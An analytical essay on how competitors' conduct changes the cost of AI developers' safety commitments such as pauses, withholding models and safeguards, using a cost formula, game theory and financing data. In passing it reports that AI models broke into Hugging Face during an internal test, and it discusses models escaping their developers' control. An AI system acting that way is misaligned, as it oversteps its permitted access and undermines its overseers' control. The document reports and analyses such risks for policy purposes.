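# How the cost of AI safety commitments depends on competitors' behaviour

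## What a safety commitment costs a developer

AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have publicly promised to slow down or hold back when their safeguards fall short of what their models can do. The cost of keeping such a promise depends partly on what other developers are doing. Suppose one developer stops training its next model for two months. If its rivals carry on, they may overtake it and win over customers who want the strongest model. If every rival stops for the same two months, the developer returns to roughly the same position, with some revenue delayed and some hardware left unused.

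### What developers promise

Most of these promises are in safety frameworks. In a framework, a developer lists dangerous abilities a future model might have, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and says what it will do when a model gets close to them. Frameworks are largely voluntary, and developers rewrite them often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, had gone through nine versions by July 2026.

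The least demanding commitment is to publish risk reports. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering the models it has released and some that only its staff use, and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Competitors' behaviour affects even this commitment. A developer may argue from marginal risk, the risk its model adds to that already posed by other developers' models, and go ahead with a dangerous model because similar ones exist. When that argument is a major factor in a decision, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, to approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and one designated officer decide.

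Other promises are to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties these safeguards to two levels of capability. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

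A promise to add safeguards becomes a greater burden when the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI then has to withhold a High model, which means finishing it but not releasing it to the public until the risks are, in the words of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, "sufficiently minimized". With a Critical model, OpenAI may have to pause, which means stopping or delaying training for safety reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule, under which developers could not continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, until they had produced structured safety documentation.

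Google DeepMind also reviews any model that has reached one of its critical capability levels before launching it externally, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Staff must show in detail how they have reduced the risks to a manageable level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended the review to large-scale use by its own staff. This extension affects the cost because a developer that withholds a model from its own researchers as well as from customers gives up the model's help with research in addition to sales.

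Some commitments are conditional and bind a developer only if its competitors behave in a stated way. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It now promises to delay models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive price or roughly double the pace of AI progress, but only in two situations. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if its own precautions are weaker than those of competitors with such models, and it has strong evidence that all of those competitors can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic (2026) has pointed out that it remains free to pause in other situations, though it has not promised to.

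OpenAI's framework instead lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The company said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

### Own cost and competitive cost

Keeping any of these promises has a direct cost, which the developer bears whatever its rivals do. It may also have a competitive cost, which arises only because rivals keep developing AI.

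OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 shows what own cost consists of. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold after several of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Hardware meant for that work had to stand idle or do something less valuable. A good part of it was probably put to less valuable use, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company's new monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the break-in had probably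 used another $4 million to $15 million of computing, though that is a cost of the accident more than of the pause.

A safety commitment can also take up staff time and delay sales. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. Whatever they would have built for customers came later or not at all. In November Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the large first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. A model that starts training later will normally go on sale later.

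A late release imposes an own cost when customers wait for the new model or keep paying for the old one, since this only delays the sale. It imposes a competitive cost when customers switch to a rival's newer model, because they would have had no reason to switch if the rival had been late too.

A developer's competitive loss from a pause is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how it would have fared without the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company at many points gave up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September 2026 and had suffered a real competitive loss, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). Both companies presented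 these sacrifices as proof of good faith, so claims about their size warrant some caution. Nolan described losing customers more as a risk than a recorded loss, with each company wanting to look careful without slowing so much that buyers switched to a more capable product.

In the clearest examples involving staff and investment, safety measures appear to have helped the developer. Amodei reports that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its six-week delay and related measures. One morning's trading proves little, particularly as the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before. Still, not every part of the competitive cost is necessarily positive.

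The balance between the two costs differs from one promise to another.

| Promise | Own cost | Competitive cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing risk reports | Staff time for testing, drafting and outside review | Usually small: rivals and customers learn something about the model's abilities and faults |
| Adding safeguards | Engineers' time, extra computing | Rivals without the safeguards can spend the same money on better models or lower prices |
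| Withholding a model | Late return on a model already paid for | Customers buy a rival's equivalent |
| Pausing training | Idle hardware, later research, later sales | Rivals gain ground in research, and perhaps customers, staff and investors afterwards |

### A simple formula

The two parts fit into one line:

**cost = F + R(1 − m)**

F is the developer's own cost, and R is its competitive cost if nobody else pauses. The share of relevant rivals that match the commitment is m. A rival is relevant if it could take customers or lead from the developer, and it matches by keeping an equivalent commitment over the same period. The developer's total cost is F + R if no relevant rivals match (m = 0) and F if all of them do (m = 1).

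If F is 10 and R is 90 for the two-month pause (the numbers are invented), pausing alone costs 100. The cost falls to 55 if half the relevant rivals match the pause, and to 10 if all of them do, which makes it a joint pause. If F is 90 and R is 10 instead, a joint pause only lowers the cost from 100 to 90. The larger R is relative to F, the more a developer should care about what its rivals do.

The formula also makes sense of the two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay, because the competitive cost of keeping its word is likely to be low in both. If no competitor is close to an equivalent model, nobody can take advantage of a delay, so R is small for as long as the lead lasts. If all the relevant competitors already hold themselves to a high safety standard, m is close to 1, at least for safeguards.

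In practice, m can be hard to determine even after the fact. In mid-August 2026, when OpenAI described its two-week pause, The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following incidents reported in late July. Anyone estimating the cost of OpenAI's pause in August would have counted Anthropic, possibly wrongly, as a rival that had not paused.

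The formula is a simplification that treats F as fixed, counts every relevant rival equally, and assumes the cost falls linearly as rivals match the commitment, so that the first to match saves the developer as much as the last. This last assumption may not hold. If buyers can all move to a single strong rival that refuses to pause, one holdout could do nearly as much damage as five. Formal models of the race, discussed later, offer a way to test whether the cost falls linearly.

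### Two games

The formula gives the cost of a pause once we know how rivals will act, but it doesn't predict whether they will pause too. The usual tool for that question is game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two games recur in arguments about AI. In each, two developers, A and B, choose whether to pause or race. The numbers are payoffs, with A's first, and higher is better. Unlike the formula, the payoffs include the benefits of a pause, such as a lower chance of disaster, as well as its costs.

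In a **prisoner's dilemma** the payoffs look like this:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If developer B pauses, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both paused. Promising each other to pause does not help, because each would still gain by breaking its promise. For both to pause, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

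An **assurance game** differs in two of the numbers:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now a joint pause is the best result for each developer, better even than racing alone. This might be because a developer fears its own unsafe model more than it values the extra lead. If A expects B to pause, A prefers to pause (4 against 3), and if A expects B to race, A prefers to race (2 against 0). Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each developer expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing gives A 4p on average and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so pausing is better when p is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives A the higher average whatever the value of p.

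In both games, a developer whose rival races scores 2 by racing and 0 by pausing, so evidence that a lone pause hurts cannot show which game developers are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the assurance game equally well. The games differ in whether a developer would rather break away from a joint pause or stay in it, and the article does not settle which is true. It reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development, and that they blamed "intense competitive pressure" for companies' inability to slow down alone, but people in either game could sign such a petition.

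The three views below disagree mainly about the sizes of F and R. On the first, R is large and F is small, so a pause costs a developer a lot if rivals keep going but very little if they all stop too. Some critics argue that F is also large, because even a joint pause delays revenue and useful products and leaves expensive hardware underused. Others think developers overstate R, because a short pause may lose little of a developer's lead and may even attract some customers, recruits or investors. Both criticisms could be right. If F is larger and R smaller than on the first view, rivals' conduct affects the cost of a pause much less than developers usually suggest.

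## The case that a pause is costly mainly when rivals keep going

Anthropic has made this argument more fully than any other developer. Its old promise to pause applied whether or not other developers kept similar promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that promise because of what the company called a "collective action problem", one that members of a group can solve together but not individually.

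Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on every developer's models. If a careful developer stops to work on safeguards while others press on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe than if it had carried on. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept both the argument and the caveat. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, likewise told Time magazine that with AI advancing so quickly, it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone if its competitors were racing ahead.

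The argument is that a developer that pauses alone loses ground, which is the competitive cost R in the formula above, and that its pause does little for public safety or even makes things worse. The formula leaves out the second claim, but Anthropic's case depends on it, because otherwise the company would have to choose between its own position and everyone else's safety. The claim deserves some suspicion, since any company would like to believe that what hurts its business also hurts the world. It is plausible if useful safety research requires the newest models and less careful developers would not do that research themselves. It also assumes that a pause would not persuade any rival to pause too.

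Anthropic's chief executive has given a reason to doubt that last assumption. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices because recruits, customers and the press reward them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If a pause had the same effect, some rivals would pause because they had seen another company do it. In the earlier example, F is 10 and R is 90. If no rival would pause unprompted but a third would follow, pausing first would cost 70 instead of 100. Still, a pause is harder to spread than a practice that attracts recruits, because it gives rivals an immediate chance to get ahead by not copying it.

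### From one company's policy to a common position

In 2026 the argument spread well beyond Anthropic's policy. In June the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic's researchers argued that a company stopping alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims, so leading developers in several countries should stop together, with effective verification. OpenAI had just published a report with a different approach, in which democratic governments would ultimately set the rules, rather than companies acting alone.

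In their July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees who blamed competitive pressure asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing improvement in the most capable models. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people describing the pressure were also in a position to resist it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

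Two signatories' personal comments suggest different solutions. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival required coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It can be enough for a joint pause in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government became involved.

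None of this shows that a joint pause would cost developers little. Employees who complain of competitive pressure are saying that R is large, which they could believe whatever the size of F. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comes closer to arguing that F is small. He argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead in AI. He also thinks they would use the time better now than in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or cheat in ways worth studying. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

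A commercial advantage, however, is a position relative to competitors. A developer can keep its advantage through a joint slowdown even if it and all its rivals sell less than they would have. Amodei's claim therefore means that the competitive cost disappears when everyone slows, which the formula already implies. The claim does not cover how much revenue and research everyone would lose. In his November essay, he called a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. One reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, a concern about rivals that would not join the pause. Another was the great benefits of AI, which a pause would delay even if every rival joined.

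Amodei's September plan also divides safety measures according to whether a company can reasonably take them alone. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's who check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. It called on governments to require the same of other developers but did not wait for them to do so. For limits on the rate of progress, Amodei instead proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on them together, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. The division makes sense if R is small for evaluators and large for speed limits. A developer that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it can keep training models at full speed.

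OpenAI's leaders reached a similar position in November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They would measure this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules had to be shared so cautious developers would not fall behind, and cited the cost of OpenAI's September pause. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

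In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrendered human control. A company with that preference should stop before losing control, even without shared rules. But stopping would not protect it from a rival's uncontrolled system, which may be why Altman and Brockman said every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. If all developers ranked the outcomes this way, they would be in an assurance game, with a joint halt as the best result for each of them. Altman and Brockman also praised commercial competition for driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. A joint pause would suspend some of that competition, so they have reasons to want the limits to be narrow.

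The developers making these proposals also stand to gain or lose from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A joint pause preserves the order of the race, which suits the leader better than a developer that was about to overtake it. The second-place developer would lose its chance to catch up even though the leader had also stopped. However, Karpf also reports that Altman and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded favourably to the proposal, although Anthropic was ahead of both their companies. They may have thought the safety benefits outweighed this disadvantage, or simply found it easy to welcome a plan that did not yet bind them.

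### The three scenarios in Anthropic's policy

A developer that thinks R is large can still promise to pause in cases where R is small. Anthropic does this in Appendix A of its policy, which lists three situations involving competitors. Most of its obligations there concern "highly capable" models, its term for the research-automating models described earlier.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
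|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors with strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
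| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match or beat it, though without necessarily delaying anything |

When Anthropic is in the lead, its promise to delay lasts only as long as the lead. Suppose it has a six-month lead and needs nine months to make its model safe. It must start the delay, but it may stop once a rival has nearly caught up, even though the safety work is unfinished. The promise therefore uses up the lead and ends at about the point where further delay would let the rival overtake Anthropic.

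The scenarios leave a large gap. If Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and one competitor is careless, Anthropic is not in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. Anthropic might still have to copy a better safeguard from the careful competitor, but the appendix does not oblige it to delay. The overall danger is also likely to be greatest in this situation. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in such cases.

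The standard of evidence widens the gap, because Anthropic must have clear or strong evidence about its competitors before any of the scenarios applies. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell, in which case it would use its best judgment. A developer that reveals little about its safeguards can therefore release Anthropic from an obligation to delay, even if those safeguards are excellent.

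The definition of a highly capable model also determines when the promises to delay take effect. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet the definition merely because AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be. If AI assistance only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It defines the threshold this way because it wants to capture the start of a dramatic, self-reinforcing acceleration. That aim is defensible, but it means AI could already be doing a great deal of the research before either promise takes effect.

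Competitors' behaviour can also change a developer's own cost, which the formula treats as fixed. Anthropic recommends that all developers of highly capable models protect them against theft by very strong attackers, probably at around the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. But it notes that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models. Each could then spend less guarding against the others. The saving may be modest, since hostile states and criminals would remain outside the regime.

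Anthropic's policy also covers the opposite case, in which competitors' conduct becomes a reason to go ahead. If the company relies even partly on the marginal-risk argument when the risk across the industry is high, its risk report must contain additional material:

- a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, and an account of how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
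- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models or advancing further
- the steps it has taken to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even when its contribution is small. These rules and the board approval described earlier make the argument slower and more embarrassing to use, but Anthropic can still use it. The policy may change again soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a separate framework on the pace of development, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough.

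### Clauses that tighten and clauses that loosen

OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework deals with careless rivals more directly. It lets the company relax its requirements after a rival's unsafe release, but only if the company confirms that the risks have changed, acknowledges the adjustment, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

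OpenAI planned to revise the framework, but it still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the current version when it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability.

Other developers' policies have depended on rivals in less explicit ways. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that it might adopt the framework's measures only if other organisations adopted similar ones. In its own framework of the same month, Meta reserved the most serious category for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. A Meta model could therefore leave that category if a rival released an equally dangerous one, because attackers would no longer need Meta's.

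Some of these clauses tighten a developer's obligations when its rivals are careful, as Anthropic's second scenario does, while others loosen them when rivals are careless, as OpenAI's does. Anthropic has both kinds, since its marginal-risk procedure can also justify going ahead because others have. Either kind may look reasonable in a single company's policy but is less reassuring when every company adopts it.

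Suppose three developers each have safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a loosening clause like OpenAI's. Developer C then releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4, perhaps by mistake. Developers A and B may each drop to 5, which is still more protective than C. If C later slips to 2, they may drop to 3. Nothing in the clause gives C a reason to improve, so one careless developer can weaken safeguards across the industry. Anthropic fears this outcome, in which the least careful developers set the pace. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective does at least keep A and B above C, since without it they could drop to C's level.

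OpenAI's condition on overall risk might stop the slide earlier, depending on the kind of risk. A criminal who wants help making a weapon needs only one unguarded model. Once C has released one, an equally capable model from A may add little danger. But the risk that a model escapes its developer's control adds up across developers, because each model could escape separately. If three carelessly guarded models each had an independent 2% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 6%. A loosening clause is therefore easier to justify for safeguards against misuse than for those against loss of control.

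Loosening clauses can also trigger one another. Suppose A is willing to release its model only because it expects B to release a similar one, and B is thinking the same about A. Both may go ahead and prove each other's predictions right, even though neither would have released its model if it had expected the other to hold back. OpenAI's clause gives some protection because it applies only after a rival has actually released a system. A clause based on what rivals will soon do gives less. For example, Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up.

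If their commitments contain only tightening clauses, developers may all wait for one another. Suppose A and B have each promised to adopt strong safeguards once the other has. They keep their promises if both have strong safeguards, but also if neither does. Each can truthfully say it is waiting for the other, and unless they agree to adopt the safeguards at the same time, one has to go first.

When there are more than two developers, one going first may not be enough to bring in the others. Suppose A, B and C all have the capability in question, and A adopts strong safeguards unconditionally. If B and C have each promised to follow only when all their competitors are careful, they will still be waiting for each other. Two of the three would have to move first. If B and C had promised to follow once half their competitors were careful, A's example would be enough to bring in both.

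Anthropic's second scenario uses the more demanding test because it requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model or close to one. A single secretive or careless company would therefore prevent the obligation from applying. If there were five such competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence that each was careful, it would have only about a 33% chance of obtaining it for all five.

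General upleveling avoids this problem, since a single competitor's better safeguard is enough to trigger it. If A invents a cheap way to catch dangerous requests, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it whatever B and C do. The clause applies only if the measure would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor and Anthropic can adopt it without delaying anything. It can therefore spread improvements such as better filters from company to company, but it is unlikely to spread a pause, which is mostly delay. A pause is also the measure that most needs someone to go first, because R is largest when nobody else has stopped.

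### The promise Anthropic dropped

The opening sentences of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. They didn't mention competitors, so a reader could reasonably have understood the promise as unconditional, and many people did. In their view, Anthropic broke the promise by later making it depend on rivals. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is costly, and strong competition is one of the main causes of that cost.

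The timing strengthens this objection. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research that would have triggered further requirements. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would have liked. The company thus removed its promise to pause just as its models were approaching one of the old policy's thresholds. The promise might soon have been tested, though this does not show that the threshold caused the change.

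One reply from Anthropic's side is that the promise was never as firm as people thought, because the company could always revise the policy and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. The point is fair, but it fits poorly with the new policy's description of the old one. According to Anthropic, the previous policy committed it to reducing its models' risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If that description is accurate, the critics did not simply misread the promise.

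A better reply is that keeping the old promise would have been worse than changing it. If a lone pause leaves the world less safe, Anthropic would have been promising to do harm. And if the company did not expect to keep the promise under pressure, leaving it in place would have misled people who were relying on it. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, broadly accepts this second point. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow, but it also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

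After Anthropic dropped the promise, it paused some training in the summer of 2026 and delayed pretraining for its next model in November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it then paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei describes the steps Anthropic took in November as voluntary and unilateral. So dropping the promise did not stop the company from holding back, and its conduct suggests that pausing alone is sometimes feasible. However, the old promise was meant to let other people rely on a pause in advance, which these decisions could not do.

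Advance notice matters to rivals as well as to the public. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer should pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. If an unconditional promise from Anthropic raised a rival's estimate of that likelihood from 60% to 70%, the rival would switch from racing to pausing. Anthropic's collective-action argument omits this benefit. The benefit depends on rivals believing the promise, and Anthropic has given them some reason to doubt it by rewriting its policy so often.

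## The case that a joint pause is still expensive

A developer that pauses still has to pay F, its own cost, when every relevant rival pauses too. Anthropic and OpenAI have said much less about F than about R. Much of the evidence that a joint pause would be expensive comes from economists and investors writing about how AI companies pay for their hardware rather than about pauses.

### Hardware, debt and investors

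The economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a data-centre campus that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that buys chips and other computing equipment, which will be out of date within a few years whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and the owner pays 7% interest on the whole $41 billion. If the campus stood idle for two months, the owner would lose about $0.9 billion of the equipment's value and pay about $0.5 billion in interest.

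A real pause would waste less than this, because developers would still need hardware to serve customers and could use some of the rest for evaluations and safety research. But a developer that pauses alone might also rent its spare chips to a rival that is still training, whereas in a joint pause the rival has spare chips too. F may therefore rise as more rivals match the pause, an effect the formula leaves out. Safeguards such as OpenAI's monitoring, which has a 20% overhead, also use computing power long after training resumes.

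Debt adds to the cost of idle time. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent about $97 billion on capital investments in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the figure for 2026 at more than $800 billion, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans, many of which require regular payments even if the hardware is idle. Van Nieuwerburgh lists delays and outdated technology among the risks to investors, and a pause would increase both risks.

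Developers have also made large spending commitments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws on the company's share-offering documents to put its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times its $131 billion in cash. A pause would not cancel these commitments, but if the payments are spread over several years, Anthropic has more than enough cash to get through a two-month pause.

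Investors might also react badly to a pause. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth depended on the same shares. The investment research firm Morningstar, in *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earned from its best models. If investors move their money from a developer that pauses to one that doesn't, the loss is a competitive cost, which a joint pause prevents. But a joint pause doesn't prevent losses from investors leaving AI altogether, which are part of F, and it might make them larger.

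That danger is easy to exaggerate. The consultancy Capital Economics expects that even a broad fall in AI investment would slow American growth without causing a recession, provided demand for AI services held up (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). Economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and Korea, would be more exposed. A two-month pause would be a much smaller shock, unless investors took it as a sign that longer pauses would follow.

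A joint pause would also hurt customers more than a pause by one developer. A company that wanted a better model would have to wait, because it couldn't buy one from another developer.

### Delay and loss

F depends heavily on whether a pause postpones sales or eliminates them. Suppose a model normally sells for twelve months before its successor replaces it. If a joint pause delays this model and all later ones by two months, the developer earns the same profits two months later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the delay reduces the present value of those profits by 1 − 1.1^(−1/6), or about 1.6%.

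Suppose the model arrives two months late but its successor arrives on time. The model is on sale for ten months instead of twelve, so if it sells evenly through the year, the developer loses about 17% of the model's sales. That is more than ten times the cost of the simple delay. In both cases the developer recovers some of the money, because many customers will keep paying for the previous model while they wait.

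The right assumption for AI models depends on what the developers stop doing. If they all stop frontier training, every later model is delayed too, and the 1.6% figure is a reasonable guide to the lost value of sales. If they all withhold finished models but continue research, the successors may still arrive on schedule, leaving the withheld models less time on sale. Joint withholding can therefore cost more in sales than a joint pause of the same length, even though it sounds milder. OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 probably fell between the two, since the company stopped some kinds of training and continued others.

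The second assumption holds for hardware even when the first holds for sales. Chipmakers keep improving their products while AI developers pause training, so the developers lose two months of each chip's useful life.

A cost of 1.6% may still be a lot of money. If a developer's future profits are worth $1 trillion today (another invented figure), a two-month delay costs it $16 billion. Developers usually compare the cost of a delay with the cost of losing the race. The $16 billion could be small by comparison and still be more than most of them would give up without a good reason.

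### Unequal burdens

A joint pause that lasts equally long for everyone can still set some developers back more than others, depending largely on what triggers it. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of the next one. If both stop training on the same day for two months, the leader stays six months ahead. If they have instead agreed to stop at a certain level of capability, as Altman and Brockman proposed, the leader reaches that level first and waits while the follower keeps working. After two months, its lead has shrunk to four months. The leader has given up something the follower has not, and would reasonably count that loss against the agreement.

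The burden of a joint pause also depends on a developer's size. Anthropic, with its $131 billion, can wait two months for a new product. A small developer that has ten months of cash and needs an impressive new model to raise more would lose a fifth of its remaining time. If it failed as a result, its larger rivals might be better off overall because they had one fewer competitor.

Companies that have to borrow at high rates are also more vulnerable to a pause. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, pays 7% on 96% of its debt because most of its customers have excellent credit, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16% (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*). Two months' interest on $1 billion comes to about $12 million at 7% and $25 million at 15%. CoreWeave would bear most of the cost of a pause if its customers can cancel their contracts,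 but the customers would if they must pay for computing they aren't using.

### Passing the cost on

Developers may be able to recover part of F by raising prices. Economists call the share of a cost increase that reaches prices the pass-through rate. If only one company's costs rise, it will lose customers to competitors when it raises its prices. The *Cost Pass Through Report* explains that in a perfectly competitive market, such a company cannot pass on any of the increase. When every company's costs rise, customers can't avoid the increase by switching companies, so prices can rise further. How far they rise depends partly on how easily customers can do without the product.

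*Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate* (Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues, 1998) measured the difference at Staples, an American office-supply chain that wanted to merge with its rival Office Depot. The study covered monthly prices and costs for 30 products that both chains sold in 1995 and 1996, using data from about 500 Staples shops. Including Office Depot's costs made it possible to separate cost changes that affected only Staples from those that affected the whole industry.

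The firm-specific rate was about 15%, so Staples raised its prices by about 1.5% if its costs alone rose by 10%. The industry-wide rate was about 85%, so it raised its prices by about 8.5% if its rivals' costs rose by 10% too. When Ashenfelter and colleagues left out Office Depot's costs, they got a single rate of 57%, which did not separate the two effects.

The study was part of a legal dispute in which Ashenfelter testified for the Federal Trade Commission against the merger. The companies objected that 17 of the 30 products were pens, which made up only 2.3% of Staples' sales. But the rates were almost the same for a second set of products, which the companies' own expert had put together for another purpose. The gap between 15% and 85% is also large enough that a fair amount of error would not eliminate it.

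If AI prices responded to costs as office-supply prices do, a safeguard that made every developer's models 10% more expensive to run would raise prices by about 8.5%, while a developer that adopted it alone could raise its prices by only 1.5%. Developers therefore have a good commercial reason to adopt costly safeguards together. But customers would pay most of the cost, and they may have legal claims if competitors agreed to impose it.

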